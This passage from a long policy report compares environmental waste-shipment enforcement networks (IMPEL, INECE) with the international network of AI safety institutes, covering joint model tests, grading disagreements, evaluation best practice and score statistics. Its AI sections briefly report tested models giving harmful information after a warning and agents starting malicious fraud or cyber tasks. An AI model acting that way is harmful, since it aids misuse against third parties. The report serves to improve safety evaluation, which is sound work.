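The trailer went back to Bremen, and police began preliminary proceedings against the French exporter. From this point on, the difference between a lead and evidence matters. A *lead* is information that gives an official a reason to look. It can be vague, anonymous or even wrong, as long as the official is allowed to carry out the check. *Evidence* has to persuade a court, so the prosecutor must be able to show who found what, when and where, that this person had the power to look, and that nobody has tampered with the material since. The defence can usually examine it and question the person who collected it.

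A telephone call from Antwerp is therefore a lead. Bremen's officials could turn part of it into evidence by inspecting the trailer themselves once it returned, much as they did with the televisions. An inspector who receives a tip can often do this without the partner abroad having to appear in court, but only if the inspector can still get to the goods. To prove that the refrigerators had already been in the trailer at Antwerp, a German prosecutor would probably need a formal record from the Belgian inspectors.

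The prosecutor obtains such a record through mutual legal assistance, in which a prosecutor or court asks another country's authorities to collect or hand over evidence. Treaties set out who may ask, what the request must contain and when the other country may refuse. Since 2017 most EU countries have used a faster procedure among themselves, the European Investigation Order, which sets deadlines for a reply. If two countries have no agreement, the UN convention on organised crime can provide a legal basis. But broadly, it covers crimes that involve an organised group and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, so it may not help a country whose law punishes waste offences lightly. The programme that supports the convention produced the UN's guide to waste trafficking laws, *Combating Waste Trafficking* (Craig, Crepet and colleagues, 2022).

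Most cases do not get this far. Gillan and Olley (2018), in *IMPEL – TFS Enforcement Actions*, report a 2017 survey with 29 respondents from 15 countries. Two-thirds had problems bringing prosecutions, and only a third always heard what became of the cases they had handed over. Respondents to the 2015 survey had named the difficulty of gathering information from abroad and prosecutors' lack of specialist knowledge among the obstacles. Four countries prosecuted more than ten cases a year, but most of those that answered had three or fewer. Reported fines ranged from €250 to €15,000. IMPEL's *Enforcement Actions Project Abstract November 2014* (2014) mentions webinars to teach inspectors about the procedures and evidence that different jurisdictions need. An inspector who knows this beforehand can take the right photographs and samples while the container is still open.

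### Interpol and customs channels

Police have their own channel for sensitive information through INTERPOL. Its *Environmental Law Enforcement Networks Directory* lists secure communications among the services INTERPOL offered police in its member countries, of which there were then 190. Each member has a national central bureau, usually part of the national police, and the bureaus exchange messages over an encrypted network.

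An environmental inspector normally has to go through the police to use this network. The national bureau checks that the request complies with national law and Interpol's rules, then sends it to the bureau in the other country, which forwards it to the right local unit. Interpol's standard form for environmental cases, Ecomessage, has fields for the offence, the people and companies involved, and the route. This process takes longer than a telephone call, but the recipient knows who sent the message and under what conditions, and both sides have a record of it. The information still counts as police intelligence, and a prosecutor who wants to use it in court will usually have to request it again through mutual legal assistance.

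Customs services hold the declarations for almost everything that leaves a port. They exchange information through a separate system, under customs assistance agreements and, within the EU, under EU regulations. Many agreements limit the use of the information to customs purposes unless the service that supplied it consents to another use. An environmental inspector may therefore need consent from both the domestic and the foreign customs service to use a foreign declaration.

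The World Customs Organization also runs joint operations in which officers report seizures and send warnings over its secure messaging system. One of these, Operation Demeter, targets the illegal waste trade, and its tenth round recorded 324 seizures in 2024. IMPEL's *Strategic Network Collaboration* describes how IMPEL supported that round with training and by sharing information among its members. Customs and environmental officials from Canada, Mexico and the United States have committed to sharing intelligence on illegal imports, according to *Trade and the Enforcement of Environmental Laws* by the CEC, the three countries' joint environmental commission.

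Environmental inspectors did not always have good links to these systems. In 2006 Nijssen and Kraan recommended that IMPEL's group improve its own password-protected website and connect its work with Ecomessage and the customs databases. They also found that cooperation with customs and police was still difficult in some countries. National cooperation looked better by 2017, when 81 per cent of the authorities in IMPEL's survey cooperated with customs and 69 per cent with police. But only 44 per cent had any intelligence capacity, down from 70 per cent in 2013, so many authorities had nobody whose job was to analyse what a partner sent them.

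### Originator control

Interpol and customs services both apply originator control. Under Interpol's data rules, the bureau that supplies information remains responsible for it and can restrict which countries have access. The EU's customs code forbids officials to disclose confidential information without the permission of the person or authority that provided it, except in cases such as legal proceedings. INECE applied a looser version of the same idea by letting each country decide what to share, but it had no common rule on what recipients could do with the information afterwards.

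Such a rule could have limited how Bremen used the tip about the trailer. Suppose the Belgian officials had told Bremen to use the tip only to decide whether to inspect, and not to pass it on. Bremen could still have searched the trailer on its return and used whatever it found. But it would have had to ask the Belgians before warning the French authorities about the exporter or quoting the Belgian message in a court file. The Belgians might have wanted this restriction because they were watching the same exporter, or because the tip would have identified an informant.

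The main advantage of originator control is that people share more when they know where the information will end up. But it also causes delays and sometimes missed warnings. If the supplier is out of the office when a recipient asks for permission, the ship may leave before they reply. A recipient can reduce this problem by asking for permission in advance, for example to warn any port on the ship's route. The supplier should also name an official who can approve further uses at short notice.

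The rule that recipients must go back to the supplier before passing on a tip also helps prevent false corroboration. If officials forward tips without naming the source, two ports may each receive the same rumour by different routes and mistake it for independent confirmation. A recipient who goes back to the supplier will usually discover that both versions came from one person.

Officials can avoid many of these restrictions by removing the details that make a case sensitive. After the 2010 campaign, INECE published descriptions of common tricks, such as labelling old batteries as plastic scrap or broken refrigerators as second-hand goods. Any inspector could use the descriptions, which identified no company. From the same case, officials can prepare a full file for a prosecutor, a short warning for one port and a general description for everyone. AI institutes can similarly prepare versions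 of a red-team finding with different amounts of detail.

### What the joint inspections found

The networks' best-known results are their violation rates, which many people have overinterpreted. The figures for the earlier IMPEL campaigns come from Nijssen and Kraan and from IMPEL's *Enforcement Actions*, and those for 2016 and 2017 come from Gillan and Olley. Isarin's *Shipments of Waste Enforcement Actions Project* gives the first results of SWEAP, an EU-funded project that continued the inspections. INECE's press release on its second campaign appeared in Green Review's *Capacity Development Key to Stopping Illegal Trade in Hazardous and Electronic Waste* (2012).

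| Campaign | Period | Participants | Checks | Reported violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPEL Seaport I | 2003–04 | 6 countries | Six seaports | About 20% of waste shipments |
| IMPEL Seaport II | 2004–06 | 13 countries | 24,052 on paper, 4,198 physical | 51% of 1,103 waste shipments |
| IMPEL Enforcement Actions I | 2006–08 | 25 countries | Over 13,700 transports | 15% of waste shipments |
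| INECE, first campaign | June–July 2010 | 10 countries | 74 targeted cargo inspections | 53% of inspections |
| INECE, second campaign | Results published December 2012 | 11 | Over 1,000 containers | 11% of containers |
| IMPEL Enforcement Actions V | 2016 | 34 countries over both years | 10,662 transports | 33.4% of waste shipments |
| IMPEL Enforcement Actions V | 2017 | As above | 11,608 transports | 30.8% of waste shipments |
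| IMPEL SWEAP, first year | 2018–19 | 34 countries | 2,776 on paper, 9,658 physical | 6% on paper, 41.5% physical |

For convenience, the table counts Hong Kong as a country. The second INECE campaign also counted England, Scotland and Northern Ireland separately.

The figures in the last column cannot show whether illegal shipments fell sharply after 2006 and later became common again, mainly because inspectors chose what to open. Imagine a port with 10,000 containers of waste, of which 500, or 5 per cent, are illegal. If inspectors open 200 at random, they will find about ten illegal ones, which gives the correct rate of 5 per cent. If they open 200 that match a good risk profile, they may find 80 and report a rate of 40 per cent. The second rate mostly measures how well the profile picks out illegal containers.

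This also affects comparisons over time. In a case study of the 2016–17 campaign, Scotland's Environment explains that inspectors used the data to target high-priority waste, which made inspections less random and helped them detect more illegal shipments. A rising violation rate can therefore reflect better information sharing. A falling rate is also ambiguous. Inspectors in Vancouver found many violations in 2006 but none during the 2010 campaign. Heiss and colleagues thought that earlier prosecutions might have deterred exporters, but also that exporters might have switched ports, changed labels or escaped notice in a period of three to four weeks.

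The rates also use different denominators. INECE's 11 per cent is a share of containers, whereas most of IMPEL's rates are shares of shipments that inspectors had already identified as waste. SWEAP's 6 per cent is a share of all paper checks. Its 41.5 per cent appears to be the 2,248 violations found in physical checks divided by all 5,412 waste shipments. Those violations equal about 23 per cent of physical checks.

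Some of the underlying data are faulty too. In the second IMPEL seaport project, Germany reported 209 illegal shipments but only ten waste shipments, because its police and customs officers carried out many checks as part of their daily work and did not count them all. Without Germany, the overall share of waste shipments reported as illegal falls from 51 to about 32 per cent. The United Kingdom reported 80 per cent of its waste shipments as illegal, while Belgium and the Netherlands reported about 20 per cent each. Different methods and definitions could easily explain much of that gap. The press release for INECE's second campaign gives a total of more than 1,000 containers, but *Effective Environmental Governance through Enforcement Networks*, a US EPA presentation (Kopsick, 2012), gives 462 inspections at 16 ports in ten countries. One inspection may have covered several containers, or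 the presentation may use an earlier count.

These weaknesses matter because governments rely on the figures. In its 2013 impact assessment for stricter inspection rules, the European Commission used inspection results to suggest that around 25 per cent of EU waste shipments broke the rules, but inspections of selected loads cannot establish the rate for all shipments. The networks could produce a better estimate by opening a small random sample in every campaign and reporting it separately. This would take a lot of staff time, since one physical check takes four to eight working hours. A quicker first step would be to record why inspectors chose each load. IMPEL's forms had a field for this in 2016 and 2017, but so few authorities filled it in properly that Gillan and Olley could not tell which selection method worked best.

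### How much depended on treaties

Neither INECE nor IMPEL began with a treaty, but their members exchanged useful information anyway. They still relied on treaties, because at most steps in the trailer's journey somebody used a law that governments had already negotiated.

| Task | Law behind it | What acquaintance added |
|---|---|---|
| Decide that a load is illegal | Basel Convention, EU waste shipment law, national definitions of waste | A second opinion on doubtful loads |
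| Stop and open it | National inspection, police and customs powers | Advice on which loads to choose |
| Warn another port | Within the EU, a duty to cooperate; elsewhere, national disclosure rules | A name, a direct number and a quick reply |
| Send a confidential police or customs message | Interpol's rules; customs agreements and regulations | Advance notice that a formal request was coming |
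| Return the waste | Take-back duties in the Basel Convention and EU law | Practical arrangements for transport and paperwork |
| Obtain evidence from abroad | Mutual legal assistance treaties; EU procedures | Knowledge of what the foreign court needs |
| Describe a new smuggling method | Usually none, if no company or person is identifiable | Most of the exchange |

Interpol is a borderline case because lawyers disagree about whether its constitution is a treaty. Police delegates adopted it in 1956, and governments never ratified it in the usual way. In practice, Interpol's members accept detailed common rules, which INECE's participants never did.

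Hong Kong's experience comes closest to an exchange without a treaty. Its officials normally worked through the authorities that each country had designated under the Basel Convention, but the United States has never joined the convention. When Hong Kong officials found American glass from old television and computer screens labelled as "plastic scraps", the United States had no duty under the convention to take it back, but the glass was still returned. Hong Kong treated the load as illegal hazardous waste, and the United States had its own notification rules for exporting used screens, so both sides could rely partly on national law. Informal cooperation can evidently succeed in such a case, but one return does not show how often it does.

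A dispute over used cars shows how acquaintance between officials can help even when the law is already in place. Danish owners received about €200 for handing in an old car for recycling, and Danish law then treated the car as waste and banned its export. Dealers exported some of these cars through Hamburg anyway, mostly to West Africa. German police could inspect the cars but needed Danish records to tell whether anyone had collected the payment. In August 2005, police, customs and environmental officials from the two countries met in Hamburg, and Denmark's environmental agency agreed to take such cars back.

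Between September 2005 and February 2006, Hamburg's police checked 850 used cars from Denmark and found that the payment had been made for 198 of them. Only 31 of these were still in port and could be sent back. The officials had solved the legal and practical problems, but the answer came too late for the rest, which had already left. Afterwards, German officials stopped finding such cars in Hamburg. They suspected that dealers were now waiting until a car was at sea before claiming the payment, and concluded that the receiving countries would also have to be involved.

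According to Nijssen and Kraan, the results of the two seaport projects also contributed to stronger enforcement provisions in the EU's 2006 regulation. Its successor, which entered into force in May 2024, gives officials a permanent forum, the Waste Shipment Enforcement Group. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, organised the group's first meeting in Warsaw in May 2025 (Wahl, 2025, *Waste Shipment Enforcement Group Launched*). Members are to share intelligence on general trends, risk assessments and experience with enforcement. This gives a legal basis to much of what IMPEL's members had been doing voluntarily for two decades.

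### Few case files inside the networks

The published record shows little exchange of complete case files within either network. INECE's participants sent forms on violations, types of waste and routes to the secretariat, which compiled the results. INECE's password-protected website served mainly as a library and a place for messages. IMPEL's inspectors came somewhat closer to this in their second seaport project, when they sent their counterparts details of illegal shipments on a standard form. IMPEL's project website held manuals, contact lists, definitions of waste and descriptions of typical cases. In 2016 and 2017 the inspectors used another online platform to plan inspections, discuss methods and upload results.

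Police and customs officers would not publish confidential exchanges, so there may have been more of them than the reports show. Any others probably took place between two authorities, or through Interpol and customs channels, rather than inside the network. *Networks and NGOs Relevant to Fighting Environmental Crime* (Smith and Klaas, 2015) notes that EnviCrimeNet, the European police network for environmental crime, also places its exchange of information "prior to the operational phase".

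IMPEL's SWEAP project has tried to go further. Its aims included working with Europol and "nominal data exchange", the police term for sharing data about named people and companies. Olley (2025), in *Enforcement Actions*, lists the project's achievements by 2024 as 90,000 inspections, 15 intelligence products, exchange visits by 134 officers and an app in which inspectors record each shipment in a standard format. The list does not mention nominal data. When IMPEL asked officials in 2017 whether they would use such an app, some raised questions about data protection.

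Contacts remain weakest in the countries where much of the waste ends up. In 2006 Nijssen and Kraan complained of a serious lack of contacts outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. An IMPEL project begun in 2020 was based on the observation that many members still had limited contact with authorities in distant regions. The same year, IMPEL and the UN Environment Programme published *Underused Information Exchange Mechanisms in Case of Dealing with Illegal Waste Shipments* (2020), an assessment whose title indicates that formal channels to these countries existed but officials were not making full use of them.

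Inspector exchanges are one way to build the missing contacts. In June 2010, Dutch and Belgian inspectors spent three days helping colleagues inspect cargo at the port of Tema in Ghana. Heiss and colleagues found that people who had met at earlier seaport network events communicated more easily during the campaign, and that informal contacts between authorities helped them exchange information faster.

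A few people have handled a large share of these contacts. Nancy Isarin managed IMPEL's second seaport project, helped write the report on INECE's 2010 campaign, later managed SWEAP and helped draft the UN's 2022 guide. Huib van Westen coordinated the Dutch part of the seaport project in 2004 and was a contact for IMPEL's work with distant countries after 2020. Long careers like these greatly help a network, but an authority that relies on them should record which kinds of information each contact abroad is legally able to send, so that a successor does not have to find out again.

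## Agreeing common methods for inspections and AI evaluations

Nobody could safely compare the violation rates from the port campaigns, because each country chose and counted its loads in its own way. Europe's environmental authorities had the same problem with factory inspections in the 1990s. One authority might visit a chemical plant every year while its neighbour went only after a complaint, and both governments could say that they enforced the same EU law. Similarly, two AI institutes can test the same model for the same skill and get different scores, because they tested it differently or by chance.

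Both networks have tried to solve this by agreeing on methods. IMPEL's members have worked on it for much longer, and some of what they agreed has since become binding law.

### From minimum criteria to a directive

In 1997 IMPEL's members drew up minimum criteria for inspecting industrial sites, and the European Commission used them for a legislative proposal the following year. The European Parliament wanted a binding directive, but the member states' governments would accept only a non-binding recommendation. Parliament and the governments adopted it as Recommendation 2001/331/EC in April 2001.

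The Recommendation covers sites that need a permit under EU law for their emissions to air, discharges to water or handling of waste. For these sites, an inspection authority should:

- plan its inspections in advance, covering the whole of its territory, and make the plans available to the public
- visit sites routinely, with extra visits after serious complaints, accidents or breaches
- check each site against the EU requirements that apply to it, and coordinate with any other authority that inspects there
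- write a report after every visit, send the findings to the operator and publish them within two months
- investigate serious accidents and breaches to find out what caused them and who was responsible.

Each country could still decide how often its inspectors visited. Authorities also had to work out for themselves how to plan inspections well, until IMPEL published the guidance book *Doing the Right Things* in 2007. An authority that follows the book lists its sites and legal duties, ranks the sites by risk, sets objectives and decides how to use its inspectors' time. After the inspections, it measures the results and uses them in the next plan.

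The Commission reviewed the Recommendation in the same year and found that only a few member states had applied it in full. Inspections still differed widely between countries, so the Commission proposed putting binding inspection rules into sector-specific laws. The Industrial Emissions Directive of 2010, which member states had to apply from January 2013, contains such rules. Every installation it covers must have an inspection plan that applies to it. Inspectors must visit the riskiest installations at least once a year and the least risky at least once every three years. If they find an important breach of a permit, they must return within six months. The authority has two months to send its report to the operator and four months to publish it.

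The Directive gives authorities longer to publish than the Recommendation did, but it adds the minimum frequencies, and the Commission can take a country to the EU's Court of Justice for not applying it. Its requirements for plans, site visits and public reports closely resemble the criteria that inspectors had written for themselves 13 years earlier. Lawmakers could start from a text that inspection authorities already knew, although IMPEL was not the only influence on the Directive.

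### How a peer review works

Written criteria do not show whether an authority follows them. In December 1999, while the Recommendation was still under negotiation, IMPEL's plenary meeting in Helsinki asked for a voluntary scheme in which authorities would advise one another on their inspections. According to IMPEL (2004), the designers wanted to ensure that an authority hosting a review could not incriminate itself or face infringement proceedings as a result. This mattered because the Commission, which can start such proceedings, was a member of IMPEL. Hosts would also help choose the reviewers and control who saw the results.

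IMPEL's *IRI & National peer reviews*, a presentation for officials, describes how a review proceeds:

1. An authority that wants a review contacts the scheme's "ambassador", an official who helps hosts to organise it.
2. Together they agree on the scope, such as industrial permits or the illegal killing of birds, and on the expertise the team will need.
3. They find a team leader and a rapporteur, who will write the report.
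4. The host or the national coordinators recruit four or five more experts, which makes a team of six or seven.
5. The team leader and rapporteur spend a day with the host, including its management, to prepare the visit.
6. The whole team visits for two to four days and works through a standard questionnaire with the host's staff.
7. The team presents its findings to the management, and the rapporteur writes a report on good practices and "opportunities for development".

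IMPEL looks for reviewers who are confident in English and willing to speak up. The questionnaire covers the authority's legal framework, permits, planning, inspections and monitoring of its own performance. IMPEL uses it as a guide for discussion, not as an audit checklist.

The drawback of this informality was already clear at the trial in Denmark in February 2001. Reviewers from Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom spent less than three days with the inspectorate of Storstrøm county, which regulated 25 large installations, and did not look for evidence to support what its staff told them. They still found that the inspectorate did not know the Danish government would probably need data from it under the coming Recommendation. They also noted a practice that others could copy, in which an inspector joined a colleague's inspection twice a year to take a fresh look at the work.

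By the time of IMPEL's presentation, 23 member states had hosted a review, five of them twice, and 202 officials had served on a review team. The presentation is undated, but the latest reviews it mentions were in 2015 and 2016. Many of the benefits probably went to the reviewers' own authorities, because officials who spend several days studying another country's inspectorate can bring back its better ideas.

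One of the later reviews took place in Prague. *IRI Czech Republic* (Nicholson, 2016) describes how the team leader and rapporteur prepared it with the Czech Environmental Inspectorate in May 2015 and returned with the full team from 8 to 11 September. The team had eight members, slightly more than usual. An official from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency led it, and the others came from Germany, Italy, Austria, Portugal, Kosovo, Romania and IMPEL's secretariat.

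The reviewers liked the inspectorate's website, its cooperation with other authorities and a system in which staff signed to confirm that they had read internal procedures. They were more critical of its enforcement, which relied mostly on fines that were often too low to deter anyone. Its only other main tools were to close an installation temporarily or withdraw its licence, while authorities elsewhere also used warnings and criminal sanctions and published offenders' names. The reviewers advised the inspectorate to link staff targets to environmental results, make better use of the data it already collected and plan training around the skills it lacked. They considered the Czech arrangements broadly in line with the 2001 Recommendation.

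### Evidence that practice changed

IMPEL's presentation lists what the 2015 and 2016 hosts did after their reviews. The Czech inspectorate developed training plans, used performance indicators and worked on the stability and security of its data. The training plans and indicators closely match the team's advice. The list includes no new enforcement tools, which would probably have required legislation.

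Other hosts also reported changes. Austria introduced an annual inspection programme with a special theme, and Turkey used its review to revise its inspection by-law. Romania changed legislation and put more resources into inspections. Italian authorities carried out more raids and began to develop peer reviews within the country.

These examples are encouraging but provide only weak evidence that the reviews caused the changes. The hosts had volunteered, so they may already have been planning reforms, and IMPEL presented their accounts as part of its case for the scheme. More raids or a new plan also do not show that factories polluted less. IMPEL does not seem to have routinely followed up, since the presentation lists returning to the host after one or two years as an idea for the future.

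### Three joint tests of AI models

The AI institutes' network began with joint tests and wrote down common methods later. The tests used *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a method for scoring the answers.

| Results | Models tested | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, multilingual knowledge | 14 for the knowledge test | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
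| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Safeguards against harmful requests; cyberattack skills (Mistral Large only) | Ten for safeguards; English, Japanese and Korean for cyber | Singapore (safeguards), United Kingdom (cyber) |
| July 2025 | Four anonymous models | Agents: data leaks, fraud and cyberattack skills | Nine for leaks and fraud | Singapore (leaks and fraud); United Kingdom, EU AI Office and Australia (cyber) |

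Other members helped translate more than 6,000 prompts for the February 2025 exercise, and each institute then graded answers in the languages its staff knew. France also supplied its own cyber benchmark, and Australia and Japan repeated some of Singapore's tests on their own systems (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025). For the exercise on agents, Kenya wrote new fraud tasks, France tried a different prompt for the automated grader, and Korea varied the models' size and settings. The United States is not listed among the participants in that exercise, although the testers used the US Center's version of one cyber benchmark.

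The network published the results on agents when its members met in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). All the named models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are of little interest now. The institutes mainly wanted to compare methods, and their explanations of why results differed are still useful.

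### Why the results differed

Some differences came from software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how all three institutes in the 2024 exercise gave Llama the same mathematics benchmark, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Singapore got a score of 89.9 per cent and the United States 96.4. The institutes exchanged their code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer in different ways, so a program could miss a correct answer and mark it wrong. They had also set different limits on the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model could produce, and a low limit can cut off the reasoning before the answer. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2. The British score was 94.8.

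Other differences came from reasonable choices. On reading comprehension, the American institute gave the model an F1 score of 82.7, Singapore 77.5 and the United Kingdom 73.3. F1 combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. The Americans had spent extra time on detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The higher score is a better estimate of what the model can do with expert help, and the lower ones may be closer to what an ordinary user would get.

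Translation can change what a test prompt asks. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "forge" someone's handwriting, which became a request to "copy" it in Malay and so sounded much more innocent. Whether a prompt asks for something illegal can also depend on national law. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian institute pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada.

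Grading was another source of disagreement. The institutes had a language model grade the answers and asked people to check its grades. People disagreed with this automated grader on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the tested model had given harmful information after a warning, and the automated grader had accepted the answer because of the warning. The Japanese institute examined 400 answers from one model. People judged 81 of them unacceptable, but the automated grader rejected only 41 of those. An institute that relied on the automated grader would have reported a failure rate of about 10 per cent instead of 20.

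People do not always agree with one another either. An English and a French annotator read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, and only the French one thought the details were enough to act on. In Korea, a reviewer who rechecked some answers reached a different verdict.

Grading was harder still with agents, because the grader has to follow a series of actions. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human graders failed them for starting the task, while some automated graders passed them because they had not finished it. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that, on average, one automated grader disagreed with human graders about 23 per cent of the time and the other about 28 per cent.

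An agent's test environment can also contain mistakes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a cyber task whose instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. These faults may not have caused all those failures, but an institute that reads only the final scores could blame the model for failures caused by the test.

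In the cyber tests, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped the models, and removing a single tool made no clear difference. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. *Temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E in their detailed analysis but as Model F in their list of key findings, and UK AISI repeats the latter in its summary. The detailed results support Model E, so a tester who read only the summary would adjust the settings of the wrong model.

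Korea and Singapore later ran a smaller test of how agents handle sensitive data in routine tasks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* lists inconsistent grading among the problems the two institutes wanted to study further. A two-partner project is a sensible way to study it, because the partners can settle each doubtful case in conversation.

### What the members have agreed

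Many of these lessons reappear in the points that the network's members agreed in February 2026. Evaluators should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly. They should check transcripts for faults, report how uncertain their results are and consider different languages and cultures. Each evaluation needs its own description, and the main findings should make sense to non-specialists. AISI noted at the time that the members had not settled how to test a complete AI system, including its tools and other software, rather than just the model.

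The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) turns the agreed points into detailed instructions. An evaluator should first write down the purpose of the test and exactly what it will measure. For example, "skill at science" is too vague, whereas "ability to answer graduate-level science questions" makes clear what a score does and does not cover. The evaluator then looks for a benchmark that measures this skill and is neither so easy nor so hard that it fails to distinguish between models.

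When comparing models, the members distinguish how a model produces its answers from how evaluators score them. Scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, because a prompt that suits one model can worsen another's performance. By this standard, the American institute could legitimately use detailed prompts in 2024, but it could not fairly compare the resulting score with one from a basic prompt.

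Finding out what a model can do at its best is called *elicitation*. Evaluators may, for example, reword the instructions or let the model reason for longer. If they tune these adjustments on the questions used for the final score, the score will be too high. The members therefore recommend dividing a benchmark into three separate parts: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last part until they have finished tuning.

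This division makes the final score less precise when a benchmark is small. An institute with 100 questions may have only 25 left for the final score. A result of around 83 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, compared with about seven points for all 100 questions. The members call their percentages a rule of thumb and note that the number of questions in each part matters more.

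Their advice on logging would have saved time in 2024. Evaluators should keep everything the model received and produced, along with the automated grader's work, and record the model's version, the company that hosted it, the version of the test code and all the settings. The host matters because two companies can offer versions of the same model with different abilities. With these records, a colleague abroad can look for the cause of an unexpected score without repeating the whole test.

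The document excludes red-teaming, studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, and tests of agents, although members had already run a large joint exercise on agents. The members say that much of their advice also applies to agents, but they refer readers to other publications, including a draft by NIST, for guidance on an agent's reliability, the software that gives it tools and manages its work, and the isolated environment in which it runs. Two institutes could therefore follow the document in full, give the same model different tools and get very different scores.

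Evaluators need to consider reliability separately because an average success rate can hide it. Two agents may each succeed in half of all attempts, but one may always solve the same half of the tasks, while the other may fail at any task. In the cyber exercise, one model's results varied on 45 of the 79 tasks, which it solved on some attempts and failed on others. Researchers at Princeton University similarly argued in their comments on the NIST draft that accuracy alone does not adequately describe how an AI system behaves.

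The network's document is not binding, but related requirements have begun to appear in regulation. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for valid and reproducible evaluations. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Agreed methods for testing AI may therefore follow a similar path to IMPEL's criteria. For agents, however, the members have not yet agreed on a text that lawmakers could adopt.

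### Comparing scores of 83 and 87

Suppose two institutes test the same model for the same skill. Each uses its own set of 100 questions, and the two sets are equally difficult. One institute reports a score of 83 and the other 87. Before looking for a reason, they should check whether chance alone could explain the gap.

A score from 100 questions is an estimate, because another 100 questions of the same kind would have given a slightly different result. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the *standard error*. For a proportion *p* of correct answers to *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 3.8 percentage points for the score of 83 and 3.4 for the score of 87. Because the two sets of questions are separate, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 5.0 points.

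A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is about 9.9 points. The interval for the 4-point difference therefore runs from about minus 6 to plus 14. Because it includes zero, the scores do not establish a real difference. With these scores, each institute would need more than 600 questions for the interval around a 4-point difference to exclude zero.

The Canadian institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives an interval of 74 to 89 for a score of 83 and warns that when two models' intervals overlap, there may be no reason to think one is better. The warning is useful, but overlap is not a reliable test. Scores of 80 and 90 on separate sets of 100 questions have intervals of about 72 to 88 and 84 to 96, which overlap, yet the interval for their difference is 0.2 to 19.8, which just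 excludes zero. Institutes should calculate the interval for the difference itself.

The calculation changes if both institutes use the same 100 questions. A hard question is then likely to lower both scores and an easy one to raise both, so the scores are no longer independent. The formula for separate sets assumes independence, so it usually overstates the uncertainty. The institutes need a *paired comparison*, in which they compare their results question by question and count the differences.

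Suppose the model answered five questions correctly only in the second institute's test and one question correctly only in the first's. The difference is still 4 points, but its interval is now roughly minus 1 to plus 9. If the two tests did not really differ, each of the six disagreements would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as five to one would then occur about 22 per cent of the time, so the evidence is still weak. The same scores could also come from 14 disagreements in one direction and ten in the other, in which case the interval would be almost as wide as for separate questions.

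Institutes that share a benchmark cannot tell from the two totals which of these cases applies, so they need to exchange their results for each question, if the material is safe to share. They can then read the transcripts for the few questions where their results differ, which is the quickest way to find a difference in method.

Testing a model repeatedly on the same questions tells the institute little more about how the model would do on other questions. If a model answers 100 questions ten times each, the institute has 1,000 answers but still only 100 questions. NIST has published guidance on statistical models that addresses this kind of confusion between different measures of performance, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*.

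A difference in scores that is too large to be due to chance may still come from the testing software rather than the model. Singapore's first mathematics score in 2024 was 6.5 points below the American score for the same model, far more than the margin of half a point that the Americans reported. The gap almost disappeared once the institutes had aligned their software.

### What a peer review of an AI institute would examine

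Joint tests compare what institutes do when they know their partners are watching, whereas a peer review could examine how an institute does its everyday work. Nearly all the subjects that IMPEL's reviewers cover have an equivalent in AI testing.

| Subject in an IMPEL review | Questions for an AI institute |
|---|---|
| Legal basis and independence | Who can order, delay or stop a test? What do its agreements with developers allow? |
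| Staff and training | Does it have specialists for each risk it tests, and who replaces them if they leave? |
| Planning by risk | How does it choose which models and dangers to test first? |
| Inspection procedures | Does it define its aims, keep tuning questions separate and check an agent's tools and environment? |
| Internal quality control | How often do people check the automated grader, and does a second person repeat important tests? |
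| Reporting | Does it give settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest, and who receives the results? |

The reviewers could adopt IMPEL's procedure with few changes. The host would ask for the review and choose its scope. Ideally, this would be one completed evaluation of an open model, so that no developer has to grant access. The network's best practice document could supply most of the questionnaire, with additional questions about agents. A team of six or seven should include a statistician, a software engineer and an expert in the danger being tested for.

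Reviewers should ask for more evidence than the team in Denmark did. This would be fairly easy if the institute has kept its logs, because they give a complete record of an AI evaluation. Reviewers could trace one figure from a report back to the individual answers, then run a small part of the test again. They could also grade 50 randomly chosen transcripts without seeing the original grades. If they found no mistakes in the original grades, the institute's true error rate would probably be below 6 per cent. That would be far more informative than the staff's assurance that they check their grader.

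An institute hosting a review would need some of the protections that IMPEL gives its hosts. A developer could use a critical review to dispute the institute's findings about its model, so the institute should control who receives the full report. It could still publish a short account of good practices and common mistakes for the other members.

The team should agree on a return visit before it leaves. A year later, the host could use its improved methods to repeat the evaluation on the same version of the model, and the reviewers could compare the two sets of results question by question. This would show whether the advice had changed the host's results. IMPEL could not establish whether its advice had such an effect from its hosts' own accounts.

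## Deciding which evaluation and red-team findings to share

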